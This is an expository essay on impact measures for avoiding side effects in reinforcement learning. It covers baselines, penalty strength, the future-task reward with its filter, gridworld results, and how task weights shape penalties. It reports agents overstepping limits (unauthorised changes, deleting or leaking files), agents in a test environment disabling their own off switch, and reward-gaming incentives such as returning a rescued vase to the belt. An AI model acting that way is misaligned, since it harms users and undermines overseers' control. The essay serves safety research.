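# Which future tasks an impact measure should protect, and how to learn them from people

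## Side effects, impact penalties and future tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer states a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A software agent then learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task does not require. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much the agent has changed its environment. The designer subtracts this score from the reward as a penalty, which discourages the agent from making unnecessary changes. The best-known impact measures check whether the agent has made other goals in the same environment harder to reach, so someone has to decide which goals to check and how much weight to give each.

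### The vase and the reward function

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The learning has worked as it should, but the reward function contains no term for the vase. A broken vase and an intact one therefore score the same, so even a tiny saving of time makes knocking it over the higher-scoring option.

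A designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but would also have to think of everything else the robot could damage, such as the room's electrical sockets and walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls listing all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". In practice, designers watch what the agent does and patch the reward function, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) objects that patching leaves out every effect the designer neither foresaw nor observed. The paper connects this difficulty to the frame problem of classical AI, the problem of stating everything that an action does not change. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the difficulty by splitting the ideal reward into a part about the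 task and a part about the environment. Designers can anticipate most of what matters for the task because they build the agent for it, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could happen.

Present-day agents built on language models have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and found at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, but that includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks where the agent should ask a question first and the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an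 unauthorised change. The benchmark counts any unauthorised change as a violation, even a harmless comment on a ticket.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents, which modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines actual damage, analyzing 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Incident reports can't establish how often such harm occurs, but they do show that some of it is irreversible, since nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

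### States, rewards and values

Research on impact measures describes the environment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made step by step. A state, s, is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, a, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward, r. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible.

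Suppose, for example, that reaching the far side of the room brings a reward of 1 and that γ is 0.9. The straight route, through the vase, takes four steps and is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The detour takes six steps and is worth 0.9⁶, or 0.531. The straight route is worth 0.125 more, so the agent breaks the vase.

A value function can be defined for a task other than the agent's current one. For example, if a reward function gives a reward of 1 for flowers standing in the vase, its value function measures how much of that reward an agent could collect starting from state s. This value is positive if the vase is whole and zero if it is broken. An "option" can then be defined precisely as a future task that an agent can still achieve from the present state, and the value function for that task measures how achievable it is.

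### Baseline, deviation and strength

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break an impact penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where s′ is the baseline, the state with which the actual state is compared; d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between them into a number; and β is the penalty strength. Lindner and colleagues use the same breakdown, and most published proposals fit it.

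Using the starting state as a baseline can cause problems because the world also changes without the agent's help. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state is gone, so a penalty that measures lost options against the starting state gives the agent an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. They call it interference when an agent stops events it did not cause in order to keep options open. Comparing instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the outset removes that incentive but can introduce another. If the task is to rescue a vase from the belt, the vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an agent that has already collected its reward may gain by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing only with what would have happened if the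 agent had skipped its latest action avoids this. But then, as the same group pointed out in 2020, an agent that has opened the front door to go shopping has no incentive to close it before the wind knocks something over. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving a car on a highway.

The strength β is a single number that scales the penalty for all impact. If it is too low, the agent ignores the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. Designers commonly start high and reduce β until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely, without β ever landing on an acceptable value in between. Raising β also increases the penalties for breaking the vase and for harmlessly moving a chair in the same proportion, so no setting of β can make the agent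 treat the vase as more important than the chair.

That job falls to the deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues give a general form for it, taken over from the 2018 work, which covers several of the leading proposals:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

Here x ranges over "sources of value", which in practice are states someone might want to reach or reward functions someone might want to maximise. Vₓ(s′) is how well an agent could do by that standard from the baseline state, and Vₓ(s) is how well it could do from the actual state. The weight wₓ sets how much x counts, and f is the function applied to the difference between the two values. In relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, x ranges over every state of the environment with equal weight. Attainable utility preservation, a closely related measure, uses a set of reward functions instead of states.

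The function f can count only losses, which penalizes the agent for destroying options, or take the absolute difference, which also penalizes it for creating them. Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions in a small environment where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. They add that the absolute difference can also discourage the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

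Most of what a measure protects, however, depends on the list of tasks x and their weights wₓ. In the room with the vase, suppose that the flower task has a value of 0.8 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, that no other task on the list involves the vase, and that β is 1. If the flower task carries half the total weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.125 the agent would gain, so the agent goes around it. If the task carries a twentieth of the weight, the penalty is only 0.04 and the agent breaks the vase. If the flower task isn't on the list, the penalty is zero. The penalty differs even though breaking the vase would do the same damage in each case.

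### Why penalising irreversible actions is not enough

One way to try to avoid this choice is to consider only whether the agent can undo what it has done, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) does. The agent learns both to do its task and to undo it. A reset policy, trained to restore the environment, takes over when the agent is about to enter a state from which it could not return. Designers don't have to decide whether vases or flowers matter. The approach also handles the original example well, since breaking the vase is irreversible and the robot can reach the far side without breaking it.

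Now suppose the task is to make an omelette, an example that Krakovna and colleagues set beside the vase. The agent cannot make one without breaking eggs, and it cannot put the eggs back together. If the designer imposes reversibility as a hard constraint, the agent may never make an omelette, however large the reward. A penalty is more flexible, because a large enough reward can outweigh it, but it fails in a different way. The usual form is

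d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where R(s; s′) is the reachability of the baseline state from the present one: 1 if the agent is already there, less if the way back is long or uncertain, and 0 if there is no way back. The first broken egg takes R to 0 and the penalty to its maximum of 1. After that the agent has nothing left to lose. Setting fire to the kitchen costs no more than cracking the egg did, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

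Very small experiments support this. Leike and colleagues designed a grid puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down into a corner is quicker but leaves it permanently stuck, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Either push makes the starting arrangement unreachable, since the agent ends up on the far side of the box. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent with a reversibility reward on this puzzle and several others. Where the agent could take a detour around a vase, the reward cut side effects from one per episode to none. In the box puzzle the agent still caused one per episode, and in two larger puzzles, where collecting coins was itself irreversible, it caused two and three. An agent with no auxiliary reward caused just as many side effects in each of these three puzzles.

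The box result may be an artefact of its toy environment, since real rooms are seldom built so that every move is final. Victoria Krakovna concedes that possibility in an interview on the podcast AXRP, but she thinks the result points to something important, that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall can no longer reach some positions, and a box in a corner can no longer reach any others. This seems right, and the omelette example supports it outside a gridworld, because most useful work uses something up.

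The reversibility penalty also involves a choice of which future tasks to protect. The baseline state is always reachable from itself, so R(s′; s′) equals 1 and the penalty can be rewritten as R(s′; s′) − R(s; s′). This is the general deviation formula with all the weight on a single x, "be in the baseline state". Krakovna and colleagues observe the equivalent fact about their own method: it reduces to a reversibility reward when the only possible future task is returning to the start. A designer who penalises irreversibility therefore protects only the ability to return to the baseline, and once the current task makes that impossible, the penalty protects nothing.

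### Other tasks in the same place

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that the broken vase matters because people may want other things done in the same room later. Someone may want flowers in the vase, which is impossible if the robot has broken it. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna accepts the converse, that breaking the vase would not matter in a throwaway environment, which nobody would ever use again.

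On this view, the penalty should depend on a range of future tasks, which are goals that someone may want achieved in the same environment after the current task ends. The task distribution F gives each task i a weight F(i), and the weights sum to 1. The agent earns an auxiliary reward according to how well it could perform these tasks from the state in which it leaves the environment. A longer list of tasks fixes the omelette case, because breaking the eggs rules out only the tasks that needed those eggs, while a kitchen fire would rule out every task that needs a stove, a table or a roof.

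Krakovna and colleagues present this as a simplification because a designer who can say which tasks might come later no longer has to define a side effect. Whether specifying the tasks is easier depends on how the designer chooses F. In their experiments, they gave every possible state equal weight as a goal, which requires no knowledge of what anyone wants. But the 2018 work had already noted that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and had suggested giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. The 2020 paper lists learning F from human feedback as a direction for further research. Lindner and colleagues reviewed the field a year later and found that both the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation still needed someone to specify which tasks the agent might later have to perform.

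## How the future-task reward is computed

Krakovna, Orseau, Ngo, Martic and Legg used simulation to measure how well an agent protects future tasks. At each step of its current task, the agent simulates dropping that task and starting another from the state it is in. The more easily it could do these other tasks, the higher its auxiliary reward.

### From one simulated task to a reward

Krakovna and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm. At time step T, with the environment in state s_T, it runs as follows.

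1. Draw a future task i at random, with probability F(i). Each task has one goal state, gᵢ, which is worth a reward of 1. Every other state is worth 0.
2. Simulate an agent that heads for gᵢ from s_T by the best possible route, and count the steps it needs, n.
3. Score the task γⁿ. If γ is 0.9, a goal two steps away scores 0.81, a goal twenty steps away scores 0.12, and a goal that the agent can no longer reach scores 0.
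4. Repeat with fresh draws and average the scores.
5. Multiply the average by β and by a factor D, and add the result to the reward for the current task.

With enough draws, the average approaches a weighted sum over all the tasks:

r_aux(s_T) = β · D(s_T) · Σᵢ F(i) · V*ᵢ(s_T)

Here r_aux is the auxiliary reward, F(i) is the weight of task i, and β is the penalty strength. V*ᵢ(s_T) is the expected score of task i from the present state. It equals E[γ^Nᵢ(s_T)], where Nᵢ(s_T) is the number of steps the best policy for that task needs. The formula uses an expectation, E, because chance events can change the number of steps. D(s_T) equals 1 if the current task ends in state s_T and 1 − γ otherwise.

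The factor D comes from reading γ as the probability that the current task goes on for another step. The chance that it stops here and a future task begins is then 1 − γ, and at the end of the task that chance is 1. A useful property follows. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted values of D add up to exactly 1, since

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + γ^T = 1

An agent whose options stay the same therefore receives the same total auxiliary reward whether it finishes early or late.

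For example, suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent has reached the far side of the room with the vase, and that F gives a third of the weight to each of three tasks: putting flowers in the vase (three steps away), switching on a lamp (two steps) and going back to the door (six steps). If the vase is intact, the average score is (0.729 + 0.81 + 0.531) / 3, or 0.690. If it is broken, the flower task scores 0 and the average falls to 0.447. Breaking the vase therefore reduces the agent's reward by 0.243β in that final state, even though nobody wrote a term for the vase into its reward function.

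In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent could still complete its current task. In their 2018 experiments, they had instead picked the β that did best on a hidden performance function, which represented the designer's true preferences, including those about side effects. A designer who had such a function would not need an impact measure. Designers could follow the 2020 rule in practice, because they would only need to check whether the agent can still complete its task.

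The score simplifies tasks in two ways. First, each task gives a reward for reaching one goal state and none for anything else. Krakovna and colleagues defend this by arguing that complicated tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has avoided breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. Second, the score depends only on how long a task takes. The 2018 work had already noted the same problem with relative reachability, which treats a state one step away as easy to reach even if that step would do great harm.

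If F puts all its weight on returning to the starting state s₀, the sum reduces to one term, the reversibility reward. Krakovna and colleagues instead weighted all states equally, with F(i) = 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Since the starting state is one of those states, they conclude that their method penalises every side effect that the reversibility reward penalises. That is correct, but the penalty can be tiny. In an environment with a thousand states, an agent that lost only the ability to return to the start would lose only a thousandth of the weight.

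### Why the agent takes the sushi

So far, the formula rewards the agent for every option that remains available, even if the threat to that option doesn't come from the agent. In the sushi restaurant, the agent therefore earns more by taking the dish off the belt, because this keeps every task involving the dish achievable.

Krakovna and colleagues define this kind of interference by considering an agent with no current task. They set the reward for the current task to zero everywhere, leaving only the auxiliary reward. They also assume a baseline policy, π′, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. W_π(s₀) is the total auxiliary reward that a policy π can expect from the starting state s₀. The auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if some policy has a higher W than π′ does, because an agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline.

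The appendix works through the smallest possible case, with two states. In the restaurant example, x₀ would be "the dish is on the belt" and x₁ would be "the customer has eaten it". Doing nothing leads from x₀ to x₁, and no action leads back. The agent can also act to stay in x₀ indefinitely. Of the two future tasks, task 0 has x₀ as its goal and task 1 has x₁.

In x₀, the agent has already achieved task 0, which scores 1, and is one step from task 1, which scores γ. In x₁, task 1 scores 1 and task 0 scores 0. Both policies earn the same amount at the first step, while the dish is still on the belt. From then on they earn

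- γβ · F(1) if the agent does nothing, and
- γβ · (F(0) + γF(1)) if it keeps the dish where it is.

Interfering pays when F(0) + γF(1) is greater than F(1), which is the same as

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

The agent has this incentive because staying in x₀ keeps both tasks open and delays task 1 by only one step. The two weights sum to 1, so at γ = 0.9 the agent has an incentive to interfere if the task that is about to disappear has more than about 9% of the weight. At γ = 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used for their exact agents, the threshold is just under 1%. With equal weights, the incentive exists at every γ above zero.

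Whether an agent interferes thus depends on the task distribution F. If a designer tried to prevent interference through F alone, by giving almost no weight to anything that will disappear anyway, the agent would lose almost nothing if it threw the sushi away itself.

### Filtering out the tasks that would be lost anyway

Krakovna and colleagues solve the problem by changing the score without changing F. They add an imaginary second agent, called the reference agent. While the real agent spends T steps on its task and reaches state s_T, the reference agent spends T steps following the baseline policy and reaches the baseline state s′_T. The algorithm then draws a future task as before and simulates both agents pursuing it from those states. The agent that reaches the goal first waits there, and the task gives a reward only when both have arrived.

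If the agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the score is γ to the power of the larger number. In general it is

V*ᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Proposition 1 in the paper proves that this formula satisfies the Bellman equation for the two-agent task. The Bellman equation is the standard condition that relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it.

In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the score is the smaller of the two achievabilities, min(γⁿ, γ^n′). If the reference agent does nothing while the customer eats the sushi, it can never complete a sushi task. The task then scores 0 whatever the real agent has done, so taking the dish no longer earns any reward. If the real agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, the reference agent can still put flowers in it but the real agent cannot. The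 flower task then scores 0, so breaking the vase lowers the real agent's reward.

The filter also prevents the agent from offsetting a loss with an unrelated gain. Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem for empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it would destroy some options and create others, and its empowerment might not change. The unfiltered future-task reward has the same weakness because it adds up scores across tasks. With the filter, the agent gets no reward for options beyond what the baseline already offered, so a new option cannot offset a lost one.

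This brings the method back to relative reachability, the group's proposal of 2018. That penalty averages, over every state g, how much harder g has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_g max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0)

In a deterministic world, R(s; g), the reachability of g from s, equals γⁿ. For a single goal the penalty is max(γ^n′ − γⁿ, 0), which equals γ^n′ − min(γⁿ, γ^n′). The first term depends only on the baseline state, and the second is the filtered future-task score. Raising the score therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount, so the two methods give the agent the same incentives. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna says she found the match reassuring. The relative reachability formula had seemed intuitively right, and the 2020 work arrived at nearly the same formula by assuming that people will want other things done later.

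The match holds only if both methods use the same baseline, and in practice they did not. In 2018 the group favoured the stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Comparing the current state with this baseline can miss delayed effects, so the group added "inaction rollouts", simulations of what happens later if the agent does nothing from each of the two states. Even with rollouts, the agent has no reason to close the front door after opening it. It receives a penalty for opening the door because the simulated wind breaks a vase, but that penalty stands whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

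The future-task method runs the baseline from the beginning of the episode, so it compares the agent's results with a world in which the door never opened and rewards the agent for closing the door. A drawback is that an agent may put a rescued vase back on the belt once it has collected its reward. Krakovna and colleagues would use the task reward to prevent this, by giving it for every state in which the vase is intact and not just for the moment of rescue. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubts that designers can do this for ambitious tasks. A cure for cancer leads to longer lives and everything people do with them, and the reward function would have to mark all of it as intended. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and said she had no good answer. Another problem, she added, is that the longer an agent runs, the less a world in which it never acted resembles the world it is in.

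The baseline matters for the task distribution because it determines which tasks in F count. The 2020 method takes the baseline policy as given, although "doing nothing" is clearly defined only in environments that have a do-nothing action.

### What Proposition 2 proves

In a deterministic environment, with the filter in place and no reward for the current task, no policy earns more than the baseline policy (Proposition 2). This is because max(n, n′) is never less than n′, so γ^max(n, n′) is never more than γ^n′. An agent following the baseline would score γ^n′, since it would be in the same state as the reference agent. The inequality holds for each task at each step, so it also holds for any weighted sum of them.

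Without the filter in the last step, a slight change in F can create an incentive to interfere. The filter prevents this for any choice of F, at least in a deterministic world, so a designer could set the weights entirely by what people care about, without checking each time whether the agent would start guarding the sushi.

However, the guarantee covers only an agent that has no current task. Filan points out that once the agent has a task, it will choose among policies that all deviate from the baseline, and the definition of interference does not rank them. For example, if two routes lead to the same goal and only one disturbs the sushi, both are still deviations. Krakovna accepts this and calls the definition the best she could find so far.

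The proposition also fails when chance is involved. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the other 90%. Their algorithm simulates the agent's world and the reference agent's world separately, so the person may knock over the vase in one but not the other. We can ignore the number of steps and score a vase task 1 if both agents still have an intact vase and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, it and the reference agent each have an independent 90% chance of keeping the vase, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent blocks the person's way, it always keeps its vase and the average rises to 0.9, so it again has an incentive to interfere.

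The 2020 paper suggests comparing the two agents under the same chance events. The person then walks in on both agents or neither, and doing nothing scores 0.9, the same as blocking. This is easy in a simulator, where the programmer can fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its chance events. Outside a simulator, the agent would have to know what the person would have done if events had gone differently. The paper offers no way to find this out, and Krakovna still listed it as an open problem in the interview a year later.

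### The 2020 gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five small grid puzzles. Sushi is the puzzle with the conveyor belt, Vase is the one with the vase on the direct route, and Box is the one with the box that can get stuck in a corner. The other two, Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3, are variants of the warehouse game Sokoban, the first with two boxes and two coins and the second with three of each. The agent has to collect the coins, and it reaches them faster if it pushes the boxes where it can never retrieve them.

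All the agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action in each state will lead to. F was uniform over all states, and the agents approximated the average over tasks by sampling ten of them. They also had to learn what doing nothing leads to from the times they had tried it. Results were similar when Krakovna and colleagues gave them an exact model of inaction instead.

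The method came in two versions. The exact version computed the value of each future task in full, but it ran out of memory on Soko-coin-3. The other used a universal value function approximator, a small neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates how easily the agent could get from one to the other. The table gives averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training, counting interferences in Sushi and side effects in the other puzzles. The exact agents had 10 runs each, and the network agents had 50 each.

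| Puzzle | No auxiliary reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact, no filter | Future tasks, exact, with filter | Future tasks, network, no filter | Future tasks, network, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase (side effects) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box (side effects) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
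| Soko-coin-2 (side effects) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
| Soko-coin-3 (side effects) | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The exact agents did what the theory predicts. They took the sushi every time without the filter and never took it when the filter was on. They caused no side effects in any puzzle small enough for them to run.

The network agents were less reliable. In the one puzzle where something can disappear without the agent causing it, the filter cut their interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. It made no difference in the other four. In Soko-coin-3, side effects fell from three per episode to 1.04, which still leaves about a third of the boxes stuck. The rate per object rises with the size of the puzzle, from 0.12 in Vase and 0.22 in Box to 0.27 and 0.35 in the two Soko-coin puzzles. Four toy environments are too few to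 establish a trend, but these figures give no reason to expect the network version to stay reliable in something as complicated as a kitchen.

The zero for reversibility in Sushi is also less impressive than it looks. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the reversibility reward stays at zero throughout. Krakovna calls this an artefact of the gridworld. The 2018 experiments had the same quirk, but relative reachability did cause interference there when the group measured it against the starting state. The agent took the sushi off the belt with that baseline, but left it alone with either do-nothing baseline.

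None of these experiments tests the choice of F. The future-task agents always used the uniform distribution, and the comparisons varied only the filter and the way of computing the values. The reversibility column could count as a second distribution, with all the weight on the starting state, but comparing one task with every possible task gives little evidence about whether weighting tasks by what people want would work better than weighting them equally. The puzzles were also unlikely to show a difference, because each contains only one kind of thing to damage. Damaging it removes a large share of all possible states, so equal weights are enough to protect it.

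The network version did not quite treat all states equally either, because it trained on goals drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had already visited. It therefore learned about futures that resembled the agent's past.

The NeurIPS reviewers initially worried that Krakovna and colleagues had tested the formula only in gridworlds, with simple rewards and deterministic environments. The reply to the reviews satisfied them, and they agreed to accept the paper. The experiments convincingly show that the formula produces the intended incentives, but Krakovna said in the interview that impact measures in general still lacked even basic tests in realistic settings, such as a simulated room with vases in it.

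### Changes to the formula since 2020

Later papers have changed parts of the formula more often than they have retested it. Some of this work concerns β. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, but replaces the fixed penalty strength with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also lets designers use any scoring function in place of the agent's own value estimates, though they still have to decide what to score.

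Other work changes the value functions V*ᵢ. In the 2020 formula, these measure what the agent itself could achieve if it pursued each task as well as possible. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, the futures that the method protects are therefore the agent's own options. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, let the value functions belong to anyone who may act in the environment afterwards, with whatever abilities they have and whether or not they act optimally. Their auxiliary reward arrives only when the agent finishes its task:

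γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s)

Here s is the final state, α₂ corresponds to β, and P(V), the probability of each value function, corresponds to F. If γ is 1, the factor D in the 2020 formula is zero until the task ends, and the unfiltered formula becomes a special case of this one.

If the agent receives the future-task reward only at the end, it may do better by never finishing when the future looks bad enough for the others to make the sum negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The 2020 version avoids it because its scores lie between 0 and 1.

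They also try replacing the average with the worst case, so that the agent receives the lowest value that any V with a nonzero probability assigns to the final state. They suggest this for avoiding rare disasters. Because every such V counts in full, however improbable it is, the designer no longer has to get the probabilities right, but one badly chosen V can determine the whole reward.

A third variant caps each value at its level in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains none for making them better off. In a deterministic world, this is the 2020 filter with the starting state as the baseline. In a restaurant with a moving belt, it would again give the agent an incentive to take the sushi.

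Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran their experiments in their own gridworlds and specified the distribution P by hand. They suggest observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as ways to obtain a realistic distribution, but tried none of them.

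## How the weights on tasks decide which side effects are penalised

The 2020 experiments never varied F, so the small example below uses a made-up room to show what difference F makes. The numbers come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

### A vase and a tray of sand

The room contains a vase, which is either intact or broken, and a tray of sand, which anyone can rake into 100 patterns. That makes 2 × 100 = 200 possible states. The vase starts intact and the sand starts loose, so an agent can reach all 200. It can also do permanent damage by breaking the vase or by heating the sand until it fuses into glass, which fixes the sand in one pattern.

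For simplicity, we ignore discounting, so a task scores 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. We also assume that nothing in the room changes unless the agent changes it, so every task stays achievable in the baseline. The penalty for an action is then β times the loss, which is the total weight of the tasks the action makes unachievable.

With equal weights, each of the 200 states has a weight of 1/200. Breaking the vase puts the 100 states with an intact vase out of reach, a loss of 0.5. Fusing the sand leaves only two states within reach, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, so the other 198 are lost and the loss is 0.99. The penalty for fusing the sand is therefore about twice the penalty for breaking the vase.

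This follows from the number of possible patterns, not from what anyone wants, because fixing a feature that has k possible values carries a penalty of 1 − 1/k. If the sand in the tray could form only two patterns, it would count the same as the vase.

Counting states also makes the penalty for damaging one object depend on the condition of the others. Once the sand has fused, only two states remain, and breaking the vase removes one of them. The extra loss is 1/200, or 0.005, compared with 0.5 for breaking the vase before the sand fused.

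A calculation in an appendix to the 2018 paper has the same property. Krakovna and colleagues work out relative reachability for a room with two vases and find that breaking the first adds a penalty of 1/2. Extending their calculation gives a penalty of 1/4 for the second vase and, in a room with more vases, 1/8 for the third. Unlike a reversibility penalty, relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but after the first ten vases, the other ninety together add less than 0.001.

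If the tasks are instead "the vase is intact", with weight p, and the 100 sand patterns, which share the remaining weight equally, then breaking the vase causes a loss of p. Fusing the sand rules out 99 of the 100 patterns, a loss of 0.99(1 − p). The two losses are equal when p = 0.99/1.99, or about 0.497.

| Task distribution | Loss from breaking the vase | Loss from fusing the sand |
|---|---|---|
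| Equal weight on all 200 states | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.891 |
| p = 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.099 |
| p = 1 | 1 | 0 |

At p = 0.9 the vase gets nine times as much protection as the sand, and at p = 0.1 it gets about a ninth as much. The losses also add up now, because no task involves both objects, so the loss from breaking the vase is p whether or not the sand has fused.

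### Weights on single states

The two lists of tasks differ in their goals as well as their weights. In the first list, as in the 2020 formula, each goal is a single state of the whole room, so it specifies a sand pattern as well as the condition of the vase.

Suppose a designer keeps the 200 single-state goals but moves 90% of the weight onto the 100 states with an intact vase, spread evenly. The penalty for breaking the vase is now 0.9, as intended. But the penalty for fusing the sand is still 0.99, because 99 in every 100 goals require a pattern the sand can no longer form. If the sand is equally likely to fuse into any of the patterns, the expected penalty is 0.99 however the designer distributes the weight over single-state goals.

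To leave the sand unprotected, the designer needs a goal that many states satisfy, such as "the vase is intact and the sand is in any pattern". The method allows such goals. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna mentions that relative reachability can use sets of states as well as single states.

The difference would matter when learning the weights from people. A person who doesn't care about the sand would rate all 100 patterns the same. If the designer turned those equal ratings into weights on single states, the formula would favour keeping every pattern available, and so would protect the sand almost completely.

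### State descriptions as hidden weights

A designer can also change the penalty without changing the weights, by changing how the agent describes the room. If the description leaves out the sand, only two states remain, "intact" and "broken". With equal weights, the penalty is then 0.5 for breaking the vase and zero for fusing the sand. These penalties match the last row of the table, apart from a factor of two that a larger β would make up. Leaving the sand out of the description therefore has the same effect as setting the weight on the sand tasks to zero.

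Some such choice is unavoidable because, as Daniel Filan points out on AXRP, no agent could ever return to a state if that meant putting every air molecule back where it was. Describing the world in terms of large objects isn't a neutral alternative, even when the objects are as natural a choice as planets. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of an AI that works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be a trivial change in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to specify which changes matter to people.

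Krakovna suggests in the interview that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in what humans value. If people prefer green vases to red ones, for example, it should record the colour, but it can ignore the exact positions of the molecules. She thinks such a description might make separate weights on tasks unnecessary, though she isn't sure.

The coarsest adequate description would deal with the sand, since it leaves out the patterns if nobody cares about them. It works less well when two things both matter, but not equally. Suppose the tray of sand is replaced by a cheap drinking glass, and the vase is an heirloom. People would rather not lose either, so the description has to include whether each is whole or broken. This gives the same four states as the two-vase room from the 2018 appendix, where the penalty for breaking either object first is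 0.5, so the agent would break the heirloom as readily as the glass. A coarser description could only leave one of them out altogether, and changing β wouldn't help because it multiplies both penalties by the same number.

Krakovna's example has the same problem. Suppose the agent can paint the vase permanently red or green. With two colours and equal weights, either choice rules out half the states. The description includes the colour because people prefer green, but the penalty is the same for both paints.

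The conjecture could still be roughly right in practice. Krakovna hopes that an agent trained on household tasks will learn suitable features by itself, and it might learn more of them for the things that matter most. Objects described in more detail do get more protection. If the description distinguishes nine places where an intact vase could stand but treats "broken" as a single condition, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.9 instead of 0.5. But the amount of detail an agent learns about an object probably depends on how much it has to know to handle it, so it might learn little about a funeral urn that nobody ever moves, even if the family cares a great deal about it. Krakovna had not tried to implement the idea, so there is no evidence on how well learned features would match what people value.

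A description can rank two features if it comes with a measure of distance. The 2018 paper proposes one for large environments, where an agent may be unable to reach exactly the right state but can get close. A state at distance x from the goal scores e^(−x) instead of 0. In the room with the heirloom, a designer could set the distance between an intact and a broken vase at 3, and between a whole and a broken glass at 0.1. The losses are then

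- 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3)) = 0.475 for the vase, and
- 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 0.048 for the glass.

That order is right only because the designer chose a larger distance for the vase. The distances now determine the order instead of the weights, and the designer needs the same knowledge of what people value to set the distances.

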